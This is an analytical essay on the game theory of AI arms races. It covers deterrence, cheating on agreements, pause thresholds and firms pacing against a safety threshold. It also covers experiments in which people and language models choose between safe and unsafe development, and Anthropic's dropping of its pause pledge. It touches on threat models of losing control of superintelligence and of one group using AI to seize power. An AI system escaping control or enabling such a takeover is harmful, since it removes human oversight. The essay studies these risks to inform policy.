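The best argument for racing is that it might lower the risk. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a 2024 essay from *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the democracies need a "healthy lead" to have any margin of error when superintelligence arrives. He thought a lead of one or two years, but not one or two months, would leave a reasonable margin to get safety right. He also saw American leadership as the only realistic way to stop dangerous AI from spreading.

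The 2013 model supports part of this, since a leader that knows it is far enough ahead takes every precaution.

Gan's figures allow a rough estimate of how much a lead could reduce the risk. In the 75% case, a well-chosen delay of up to a year lowered the risk to 47%. Suppose a country starts with a 90% chance of winning and a 75% risk, and uses its whole lead for that delay, so that its chance of winning falls to 50%. Its expected payoff rises from about 0.23 to 0.27 even at an enmity of 1, and from 0.24 to 0.40 at an enmity of 0.5. A leading country facing that much danger should therefore be willing to give up most of its lead for safety.

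The size of the benefit depends on the AI Futures Project's illustrative risk estimates. Gaining it also requires all the leading companies to slow down together, so a country would need a common rule for its companies before it could use its lead this way. A single company is only months ahead of the next, so it has much less time to spare than the United States does against China.

A careful faction has a stronger case for using a lead it already has than for racing to get one, but racing can still benefit it. Suppose the faction would run a 10% risk of disaster if it built advanced AI first, and its rival would run a 30% risk. With even odds of being first, the overall risk is 20%, and at an enmity of 0.5 the outcome has an expected value of 0.625 to the faction. Now suppose racing raises its chance of being first to 60% and its own risk to 15%. The overall risk rises only to 21%, because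 the rival is less likely to be first, and the expected value to the faction rises to 0.65.

The rival may speed up too. If it cuts its own precautions until the odds of winning are even again, and the risk of disaster if it wins rises to 40%, the overall risk is 27.5% and the careful faction's expected payoff is only 0.575. In this example, racing is worthwhile only if the chance of such a response is below one in three.

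Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that if one country races, its rival is likely to respond, because the rival then has a reason to fear falling behind. The rival may also conclude, perhaps wrongly, that mutual restraint is impossible. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, but they consider that situation unrealistic. As evidence, they argued in 2025 that no real race had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI and researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries. That claim is harder to defend in late 2026. But even a country that can't stop its rival from racing can still influence how fast the rival goes.

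Advocates of racing also say that slowing down does little for safety, because researchers need powerful AI both to study and to help with their work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that faster progress leaves less time to learn from each generation of AI. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have each model for half as long before a stronger one replaces it. Safety tests are also of little use if a developer won't stop after a bad result for fear of losing the race.

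Even a careful leader can't control all of the risk, because a lead wide enough to allow years of caution may also convince a rival that it must attack before it is too late. Sarah Kreps, in the Perry World House and RAND collection, sees more danger in the long uncertain period before advanced AI arrives, when governments may misjudge each other's capabilities and intentions. She suggests that a faster, more transparent race could be more stable. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that speed leads companies and countries to cut corners. Kreps's proposal also depends on rivals being open with each other, but a government that thinks it is racing for a decisive advantage has good reason to keep its progress secret.

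Each side may also believe that it is the more careful one. If each puts its own risk of causing disaster at 10% and its rival's at 30%, at least one of them is wrong.

### When is it worth breaking an agreement?

The break-even test assumes that somebody wins even if a faction holds back. Two states might instead agree to restrain AI and preserve the balance of power, but each would then have to decide whether to cheat. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) models that decision. The guarantees are proposed devices on AI chips that would let states check or enforce rules about how others use the chips.

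Aarne and Petrie set the value of the agreement to each state at 1. U(W) is the value of winning a race, compared with keeping the agreement. P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in catastrophe for both states, and P(W | D) is a state's chance of winning if it is the first to cheat. The loser gets 0, as in a catastrophe. Cheating is a bad choice as long as

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1.

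If keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5 and P(doom) is 0.1, then winning is worth 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 after accounting for the risk of doom. A state should then keep the agreement unless it has more than a 74% chance (1 / 1.35) of winning by cheating. Aarne and Petrie think fast detection could keep that chance well below 74%, because the other state would start racing soon after the first cheated.

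The risk of 0.1 is loosely based on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie assumed that a race without coordination would be more dangerous than that. The value of 1.5 for winning is a compromise. Winning would be worth between 2 and 10 if states valued territory and resources in proportion to the amount, but about 1 if they mostly wanted to keep what they had. At a value of 2, a state would cheat if its chance of winning were above 56%, which even a small lead might give it. Raising the risk to a third would push that threshold back up to 75%.

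If P(doom) is high enough, cheating on the agreement is a bad choice even for a state certain to win. Aarne and Petrie put this threshold at 1/U(W), but their inequality implies 1 − 1/U(W). When winning is worth 1.5, the correct threshold is 33%, not 67%, so a lower risk of doom is enough to protect the agreement than they say.

The payoff of 0 for the loser amounts to an enmity of 1. Aarne and Petrie admit that this is unrealistic, since states would probably prefer conquest by humans to destruction by AI. Raising the loser's payoff to 0.3, which reduces enmity to 0.8, lowers the threshold for cheating from 74% to 68%. Lower enmity makes racing more tempting here, although it had the opposite effect in the break-even test. The agreement is worth 1 however a state feels about losing, so a milder defeat raises only the expected payoff of cheating. In the break-even test, a state that holds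 back may also lose, so a milder defeat makes holding back more attractive too.

The inequality also treats the danger as fixed, but a state that is far ahead can use some of its lead to take precautions. If winning is worth 1.5 and P(doom) is 0.4, cheating isn't worthwhile even if victory is certain. But if the leader could halve P(doom) to 0.2 by slowing down once ahead, cheating would be worthwhile whenever its chance of winning was above 83%. Aarne and Petrie accept that, for this reason, their model somewhat overstates the stability of very weak agreements. A state that could hide its violation long enough to build such a lead might be tempted to cheat because it took the danger seriously and trusted itself to be careful.

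## Does fear of a shared disaster stop rivals from racing?

Whether an agreement to restrain AI survives depends on what each side would do if it trusted the other to comply. A state might cheat anyway because it most wants to win alone, or it might keep its word because it fears AI more than it wants to win. Game theorists treat these as two different games, and recent papers differ on which one the AI race resembles. The rivals in most of these papers are states such as the United States and China, but in the last model below they are companies.

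### Two games that differ by one number

In both games, states A and B each choose whether to restrain AI or race, and neither sees the other's choice first. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, racing is best whatever the rival does:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| A races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

If state B holds back, state A gets a payoff of 12 by racing and 10 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although both could have had 10. Promising to hold back doesn't change this, because each state does best by breaking its promise.

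In the *trust dilemma*, each state prefers restraint if the other restrains:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A state that races alone now gets 2 instead of 12, and the other payoffs stay the same. A now does best to restrain if B restrains, but still does best to race if B races. The game has two equilibria, one in which both restrain and one in which both race. Both states prefer mutual restraint, but a state that restrains while its rival races gets the worst payoff.

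A state therefore needs some confidence that its rival will hold back, though perhaps not much. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *q*, A's expected payoff is 10*q* from restraint and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) from racing. Restraint is better once *q* passes 1/9, or about 11%. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 instead of 10, *q* would have to pass 50%. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing even if it is certain its rival will hold back.

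### The reasons for racing as reasons against it

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use the payoffs in the second table to describe a race for superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. For the sake of argument, they accept two assumptions behind the case for racing: that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. They argue that if both assumptions are true, the race is too dangerous to join.

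One danger is that China might attack an American AI project before the finished system could disable China's nuclear deterrent. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small. In a war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, states that fell behind in such a race regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

They see three ways for the United States to avoid this danger, and find none of them satisfactory. China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no race to win. The United States might keep the project secret, but the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union, and a superintelligence project would need enormous amounts of equipment and electricity. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave any time for safety.

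The second danger is losing control of the system, which is more likely if AI improves as fast as it would probably have to for one side to gain a decisive advantage. The third danger exists even if people keep control of the system, because the few in charge of it could overpower everyone else in their own country. The United States might then lose the democracy it was trying to defend, even after winning the race.

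These dangers create a trust dilemma because a state that wants only security gains nothing by beating a rival that has already stopped. Even a modest chance of war or disaster is then enough reason to stop too. But the same state may race if it doubts its rival. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead, but it would hold back if an agreement reduced the 20% to less than 10%.

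The argument is weaker if a government wants more than security. A government that hopes for world leadership, or for rapid growth and new medicines, gives something up by stopping, so a modest danger may not deter it. A state can also race without a single national project that a rival could identify and attack, for example by helping private companies with contracts, energy and export controls. The United States and China have already competed over AI for years without going to war, but that may only be because neither yet believes the other is close to a decisive advantage.

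Leaders may also rank the outcomes differently from their citizens. Concentrated power is a danger to the public, but a leader who expected to hold that power might count it as a benefit. Suppose A's citizens value racing alone at 2, as in the second table, and their leader values it at 12. The leader will race whatever B does. B's leader would prefer mutual restraint but can see that A will race, so B races too. One such leader is enough to cause a race that neither population wants. But war and loss of control also threaten leaders, so a leader would need to be very ambitious, or very doubtful about the danger, to value racing alone that highly.

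### How much fear does a pause require?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculated how bad a disaster would have to be for states to pause even though they want to win. In their model, a safe victory is worth 1 to a state. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − *W*, where *W*, the *winner's advantage*, is between 0 and 1. A disaster is worth −*C*, where *C* is the cost of losing control of superintelligence.

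Each of the two states either races or pauses. If a state races and wins, it causes a disaster 15% of the time, while a winner that paused causes none. Racing also improves a state's chance of winning as much as an extra 0.15 of capability would. The *capability gap*, Δ, is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard. The higher the *technological uncertainty*, σ, the more luck affects who wins. When σ = 0.1, racing against an equally capable state that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

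Let *q* be a state's chance of losing if both make the same choice. If its rival pauses, the state does best to pause when

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) × [1 − exp(−0.15/σ)] × *q* − 1.

If its rival races, it does best to pause when

*C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15) × [exp(0.15/σ) − 1] × *q* − 1.

The second threshold is higher for the values of σ that Roussel and colleagues plot. A state that pauses alone gives up much of its chance of winning and still faces the rival's 15% risk.

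Each state has both thresholds, and together they divide the possible races into four "worlds". In *Preemption*, the only equilibrium is a race. In *Trust*, both states may race or both may pause, as in the trust dilemma. In *Subversion*, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. In *Safe Harmony*, both pause. With *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas give these ranges for *C*:

| Capability gap, Δ | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
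|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

A small gap makes it harder to leave the Preemption world, because the laggard is more tempted to race than an equal would be. But it also makes the frontrunner more willing to pause alone, and if the frontrunner will do so, a laggard that prefers a joint pause will pause too. At a gap of 0.2, a frontrunner that pauses still wins 62% of the time against a laggard that races. By racing, the laggard raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%, so it races unless it strongly fears disaster.

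A larger role for luck and a smaller prize for winning both favour a pause. If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1 for two equal states, a joint pause becomes possible at a *C* of 0.8 and is the only equilibrium above 2.2. If σ stays at 0.1 and the prize, *W*, falls to 0.7, the thresholds are 0.8 and 5.9. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. But one of the two states always wins in their formula, so σ plays the same role as luck in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

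A cost above 1 differs from the 2013 model mostly in scale, although Roussel and colleagues also present it as a departure. In the 2013 model's terms, a state's enmity here is *W*/(1 + *C*). Two equal states can sustain a pause if their enmity is below about 0.39, and pausing is their only equilibrium if it is below about 0.10. The more important change is that states must choose between racing and complete safety, whereas in the 2013 model they could reduce their precautions by small amounts.

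In this model, a state that pauses can still win, so a pause is closer to slow, careful development than to a permanent ban. The payoffs would be different if nobody ever built superintelligence.

The 15% risk estimate is based on surveys of AI experts. It is higher than the usual median forecast for human extinction because it also covers outcomes such as a permanent loss of human control. The survey questions were about advanced AI in general, not the risk that a race adds.

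The same 15% also determines how much racing helps a state to win. If both effects double to 30%, two equal states can sustain a pause once *C* reaches 0.6 instead of 1.6, but pausing becomes the only equilibrium when *C* reaches about 21 instead of 9. Racing is more dangerous in this case, so the states are more willing to pause together. But a state that paused alone would lose more ground to its rival, so each is less willing to do that. Judging how likely a pause is therefore requires separate estimates of how much risk racing adds and how much it helps a state to win.

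Roussel and colleagues believe that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as costly. They cite open letters from researchers, a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025. This evidence shows growing concern, but not that any government is near a threshold. Evidence that AI is powerful enough to be dangerous may also convince governments that AI would be decisive, which would raise *W* along with *C*. Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that a ruling party that faces an election every four years may put short-term gains ahead of its country's long-term interest.

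### How the disaster can drop out of the decision

In *The Suicide Region*, a December 2025 paper, David Tan concludes that the prospect of a worse disaster would not slow the race. His model has two states that could each deploy human-level AI. The AI costs *I* to build and deploy, and is worth *V* to the state that deploys it first and nothing to the other. It works as intended with probability π; otherwise, each state loses *D*.

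A state that deploys first expects

π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*.

If its rival deploys first, it expects

−(1 − π)*D*.

The advantage of going first is the difference between these, π*V* − *I*. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both lines, so it cancels. Tan calls this the *cancellation effect*.

For example, suppose *V* is 100, π is 0.8, *I* is 10 and *D* is 500. Going first is worth −30 and following is worth −100, so going first is better by 70. Raising *D* to 5,000 lowers the payoffs to −930 and −1,000, but going first is still better by 70. Both states would prefer that nobody deploy the AI, but each would rather deploy it than let its rival do so.

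The *suicide region* is the range of values for *V* in which a state deploys to get ahead of its rival even though it expects a net loss from deploying. In the example, the region runs from 12.5, where going first becomes better than following, to 137.5, where deployment becomes worthwhile in itself. A worse disaster (a larger *D*) widens the region because it raises the upper limit and leaves the lower one unchanged.

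Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a first strike normally survives, so waiting is worth about 0 instead of −100. The loss from a failed attack then counts only against striking, so it no longer cancels out. With the same numbers, a state would strike first only if victory were worth more than 137.5.

Fear of disaster also affects the decision to race if each state thinks it is the more careful one, but then it speeds up the race. Suppose a state believes that its own AI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. It then thinks that going first lowers the chance of losing 500 by 10 percentage points. That reduction is worth 50, so its expected advantage from going first rises from 70 to 120. A worse disaster would give it an even stronger reason to deploy first.

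Tan therefore doubts that a *warning shot*, meaning a serious but survivable AI accident, would end the race. If people concluded only that a disaster would be worse than they had thought, the decision to go first would stay the same. In Roussel and colleagues' model, however, increasing the harm a disaster would do can move states from a race to a joint pause.

The cancellation holds only if the disaster is equally likely and equally harmful to a state whoever deploys, and if the rival is about to deploy should the state hold back. In the example, if a state could count on its rival to wait, waiting would be worth 0 and deploying −30. The state would therefore do best to wait if its rival waits and to deploy first if its rival is about to deploy, which is a trust dilemma. Tan's payoffs show that fear of disaster doesn't restrain a state that already expects its rival to deploy, but they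 don't show that rivals must race.

Tan partly accepts this. If reliable monitoring showed that a rival could not deploy for a long time, he expects the leader to weigh the danger normally again. He also warns that monitoring could backfire, because a laggard that sees its rival about to finish might rush out an unsafe system.

The argument also assumes that delay does not reduce the danger. Tan's model lets safety improve with time, but his comparison has both states deploy at the same moment. Suppose instead that one state holds back and its rival takes long enough to raise π from 0.8 to 0.95. Following is then worth −25, better than the −30 from going first at once. If *D* is 5,000, following is worth −250 and going first −930. So when waiting improves safety, the size of the disaster matters a great deal.

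### Firms that can slow down and speed up again

In Roussel's model, states choose once, and in Tan's they choose a single moment to deploy. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can keep adjusting their speed between 0 and 1, while the highest level of capability that counts as safe rises at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1. A disaster can strike only while the leader's capability is above this safety threshold, at a rate λ called the hazard. It ends both firms' profits for good.

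In the simplest version, the hazard is the same however far the leader is above the threshold. Progress raises a firm's own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate, β. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow at rate α − β. If both move with the safety threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call *pacing*, profits grow at only *g*(α − β), but the firms face no hazard.

Suppose the firms start level at the threshold, each earning profits at a rate of 1, and discount future profits at rate *r*. Their expected total profits are then

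racing: 1/[*r* + λ − (α − β)]

pacing: 1/[*r* − *g*(α − β)].

Pacing pays at least as much if its denominator is no larger than the one for racing, which is true when

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth that each firm gives up when both slow down. If the hazard is smaller than that, no pacing equilibrium exists. Either firm can race alone and earn at least as much as it would if both raced, because its rival can't overtake it.

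But racing can persist even when both firms would earn more by pacing. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses growth of (1 − *g*)α, which is more than (1 − *g*)(α − β), because it gets no benefit from a slower rival. It is willing to do this only if the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α. Between the two cutoffs, each firm wants to pace if the other will join in and to race if it won't. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the regions are these:

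| Hazard | In the example | Which profiles are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

If the discount rate is 3 and the hazard is 0.9, pacing is worth 0.400 to each firm and racing is worth 0.345. If one firm is at the threshold and the other is 0.1 behind, the leader's decision depends on what it expects its rival to do once they are level. Slowing to the speed of the threshold is worth 0.370 to the leader if the rival catches up and then starts pacing. If the rival catches up and keeps racing, slowing is worth 0.340, less than the 0.345 the leader gets from racing at once.

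The follower can do less than the leader to start a slowdown, because the hazard depends only on the leader's capability. If the follower slows down, nobody's immediate risk falls, and the leader has more reason to keep its advantage.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and a hazard of 0.9 now rules out the racing equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress prevents racing less reliably if the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold. Firms that race stay close to a fast-moving threshold, where the danger is small, so a racing equilibrium can persist even if safety advances almost as fast as capability.

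Pacing also depends on where the firms start. In the example with a hazard of 0.9, two equal firms do best to pause if they are only slightly above the threshold. If they are more than about 0.06 above it, they earn more by racing forever than by waiting for safety to catch up, because they would give up growth during the wait while still being in danger. If AI companies have already gone well past what they know how to make safe, the model therefore gives much less reason to expect restraint. Nobody knows where that threshold is for real AI systems, or whether companies would agree on it.

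### When a rival's progress or intentions are hidden

To measure how much secrecy weakens restraint, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm's new capabilities stay secret for a fixed period, until the firm deploys them. A firm can therefore race for that whole period before its rival notices, and by then it has a lead that the rival can never close.

With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.9, pacing can survive a delay of up to 0.61 units of time, where one unit is the time a firm takes to gain one unit of capability at full speed. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit is only 0.09. When the hazard is above the upper cutoff, pacing survives any delay, because racing is too dangerous to be worthwhile even if the rival never finds out. Secrecy therefore weakens pacing most at middling levels of danger, where restraint depends on the threat of a renewed race.

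This version counts only the danger from deployed systems. If a firm's secret internal systems could also cause a disaster, a hidden race would be riskier for the firm that started it, and perhaps less tempting.

An earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), examines firms that can stop but not start again. If news of a stop reaches the rival too slowly, neither firm may be willing to stop first, and one possible equilibrium is a race that continues until disaster strikes. Mistrust can have the same effect even if both firms are rational. If each thinks it likely enough that the other is a "crazy type" that would never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With more trust, stopping at once is also an equilibrium. Katzke and Futerman's claim that rational states need little reassurance thus depends on each state believing that the other is rational, which may be hard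 to establish during a race.

### Can the loser still respond?

The models disagree partly because they make different assumptions about how the race ends. In Tan's model, the race ends once one state deploys human-level AI, and the other can do nothing about it. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no such endpoint, so a firm that falls behind can speed up again.

If one more step in AI gave its owner a decisive advantage, a threat to resume racing would not deter a rival from taking that step, because the loser could no longer catch up. Rivals would then hold back only if they feared the disaster itself, or a threat to stop the leader before it finished. Katzke and Futerman assume such a sudden advantage, so their case for restraint holds only if the dangers of racing outweigh the value of winning. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can restrain each other at lower levels of danger, provided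 progress is gradual and visible.

The models also differ on what one side achieves by holding back alone. In Tan's comparison it achieves nothing, because the rival deploys at once with the same chance of disaster. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses alone removes the risk only if it still wins. In Fudenberg and Koh's, only the leader can reduce the danger. A leading company or country may therefore have a good reason to slow down that the one behind it lacks.

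In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster costs a firm only its future profits, so its owners treat human extinction as no worse than bankruptcy. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the losses to everyone else. In Tan's comparison, counting those losses would change nothing if the rival was about to deploy anyway, because they would also appear on both sides and cancel.

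## What do people and AI companies do under competitive pressure?

The models so far assume that each faction weighs the danger against the prize and picks whatever serves it best. Researchers have begun to test this by having people and AI models take the role of rival companies in a game. AI companies have also left a record of what they promised and what they then did.

### A race between strangers

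In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers online and asked each to run a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose simultaneously between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward one step, and unsafe development one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one.

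The race lasted at least five rounds. It then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so races lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever had taken the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

The winner could also suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development. If it had done so in every round, the probability was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The loser faced no risk of a setback and kept its points from the individual rounds.

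For players who make the same choice in every round, the rules imply these expected earnings in points:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, a player earns more from unsafe development whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones. When it is 60% or 90%, the choice between safe and unsafe development is a trust dilemma, because each player does best by matching the other.

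But players could also mix safe and unsafe choices, and a single unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival that always plays safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that one choice carries a 10% risk of a setback and raises expected earnings from 59 points to about 99. With a maximum of 60%, expected earnings rise to about 103. When both players are otherwise playing safe, one unsafe choice is therefore about equally tempting in both groups.

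Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished the experiment. After the first round, players chose unsafe development 64.0% of the time on average when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would choose unsafe development less often at 90% than at 60%, but the data did not support this. Nor did the data support their other advance prediction, that a player's taste for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, would predict unsafe choices.

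They added the 10% group later. Its higher rate of unsafe play suggests that people do respond to large differences in danger, but the groups also differed in other ways. About 69% of the players analysed in the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. Once the analysis allowed for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk, the difference in unsafe play was no longer statistically significant.

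### Did players copy their rivals or fear falling behind?

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted. The clearest was that players tended to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so. In their fullest analysis, if a player who had just played safe had a 50% chance of choosing unsafe development after a safe move by the rival, that chance would be about 65% after an unsafe move.

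Some of this may reflect lasting differences between pairs. If both members of a pair like to take risks, each will often choose unsafe development just after the other has, even if neither is reacting to the other. An analysis that accounted for such differences found a weaker link, just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, those further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development. This result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant (*p* = 0.113) when the analysis left out each player's first-round choice. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development, by contrast, those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. It is safer to conclude that people respond to a rival's carelessness by becoming careless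 too than that falling behind makes them careless.

The experiment also can't show that competition made anyone take more risk, because every player had a rival. Unsafe development earned more points in each round regardless of the prize, so some people might have chosen it just as often when playing alone. Comparing these players with a group that had no rival, or a smaller prize for winning, would separate the risks people took to win from those they took for the extra points each round.

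### Language models in the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) compared seven language models with the human players in the same two-player race. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. For three of Google's Gemini models, it ranged from 73% to 83%.

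The models also differed in how they responded to the danger. These are the percentages of unsafe choices for the five models whose rates Pham and colleagues break down by risk, over whole races, with the human figures from the second round onwards:

| Maximum risk | People | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
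| 10% | 64.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 83.8 | 57.7 | 12.3 |
| 60% | 55.8 | 80.1 | 72.3 | 70.8 | 49.6 | 15.1 |
| 90% | 56.4 | 69.9 | 53.9 | 62.6 | 56.7 | 14.5 |

Claude Opus 5 distinguished most sharply between risk levels, choosing unsafe development almost every time at the lowest and almost never at the highest. Fernández Domingos and Han found a similar pattern in a model where strategies that earn more points spread through a population of players. At the model's main setting, unsafe play makes up 99.2% of choices when the maximum risk is 10%, 98.0% at 60% and 1.9% at 90%. People's choices changed far less with risk. The model came close to the human data only when its players switched strategies more randomly and responded weakly to earnings. If the people who run AI companies respond as weakly, new evidence of danger will slow a race less than models that assume careful calculation predict.

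Averages can hide differences in how players choose their moves. When Pham and colleagues used a statistical model to predict each choice, the rival's previous move received 48% of the weight for people and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5. For GPT-5-nano, it received only 4%, and the gap between the players received 44%.

A model's instructions could affect its choices more than any feature of the race. Pham and colleagues told models they were playing an executive with one of six attitudes to risk. Changing the executive from the most cautious to the most daring raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured taste for risk had almost no connection with how they played. Some models' low rates of unsafe choices are therefore poor evidence of a settled preference for safety, since one sentence in the prompt could sharply raise them.

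Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16.2% of the time with three players, 26.8% with four and 21.9% with five. For GPT-5.4-nano, the rates were 83.7%, 87.0% and 84.0%. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily as the number of players grew. These races do not test the 2013 model's prediction that more teams usually mean more risk, because changing the number of players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt.

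In the larger groups, GPT-5-nano took more risks when behind, as long as its instructions did not mention attitudes to risk. It chose unsafe development 19.7% of the time when leading or tied for the lead and 33.1% when last. With more daring instructions, it chose unsafe development more often when leading than when last. This is probably because unsafe choices move a player forward, so players that often make them tend to be in the lead. The same problem affects any attempt to judge from behaviour whether leaders or laggards are more careless, including among real companies.

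A model can also produce sensible-looking moves without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested how well Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model not among the seven, understood it. The model recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22.2% of the time and calculated expected earnings correctly 16.7% of the time. They did not give the seven models the same test, so some of those may not have understood the game.

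### What the games leave out

In these games, a setback hurts only the winner who took the risk. If a careless winner loses everything, its rival is no worse off than if the winner had kept the prize. Players therefore never had to decide whether to endanger someone else, and never had to fear a rival's accident. In the 2013 model, the same failure would have ruined both players. Adding a shared disaster to the games could make people more careful, because they would have more to lose. It could also make them race harder if each thought the rival was more likely to cause the disaster.

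The players also could not talk, make agreements or punish each other, and they were risking only a few pounds. An AI company has a board, employees who may resign, customers and regulators, and the decision to release a model involves many people over months. The games show that strangers with no quarrel and little at stake can both act carelessly, but they cannot show how often companies do the same or how much danger a company would accept.

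### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic gave the clearest example of a company citing its rivals as a reason to loosen a safety promise when it revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a set of voluntary rules for handling catastrophic risks. Under the original 2023 policy, Anthropic could not train or deploy a model beyond certain levels of capability without adequate safeguards, and had to pause if they weren't ready, whatever other companies did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment.

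Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. According to the policy, if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

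Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition for the change. It said that its capability levels had turned out to be much vaguer than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not use those tests to argue that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to show that the risk was high either. It also said that a company acting alone might be unable to put some of the strictest safeguards in place. It cited, for example, a RAND report which found that protecting a model from the most capable states was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

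Without rivals, Anthropic would probably still have rewritten much of the policy, because its thresholds would still have been vague and it would still have been unable to keep out the most capable spies. But it would have had much less reason to drop the promise to pause, since it could have waited without falling behind or being overtaken by a careless developer. Competition therefore explains the end of the pledge better than the rest of the revision. Profit may also have been a motive, since a pause costs money even without a rival, and a company would rather blame its competitors than its investors.

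Anthropic was partly predicting the competition it cited. It acknowledges in its policy that no developer has yet had to pause while others continued, but considers this likely enough to prepare for. Its claim that one developer pausing alone could make the world less safe also depends on rivals being considerably more careless than the developer that pauses. In Gan's model, where all three companies are equally careful, a company that slows down alone reduces the total risk.

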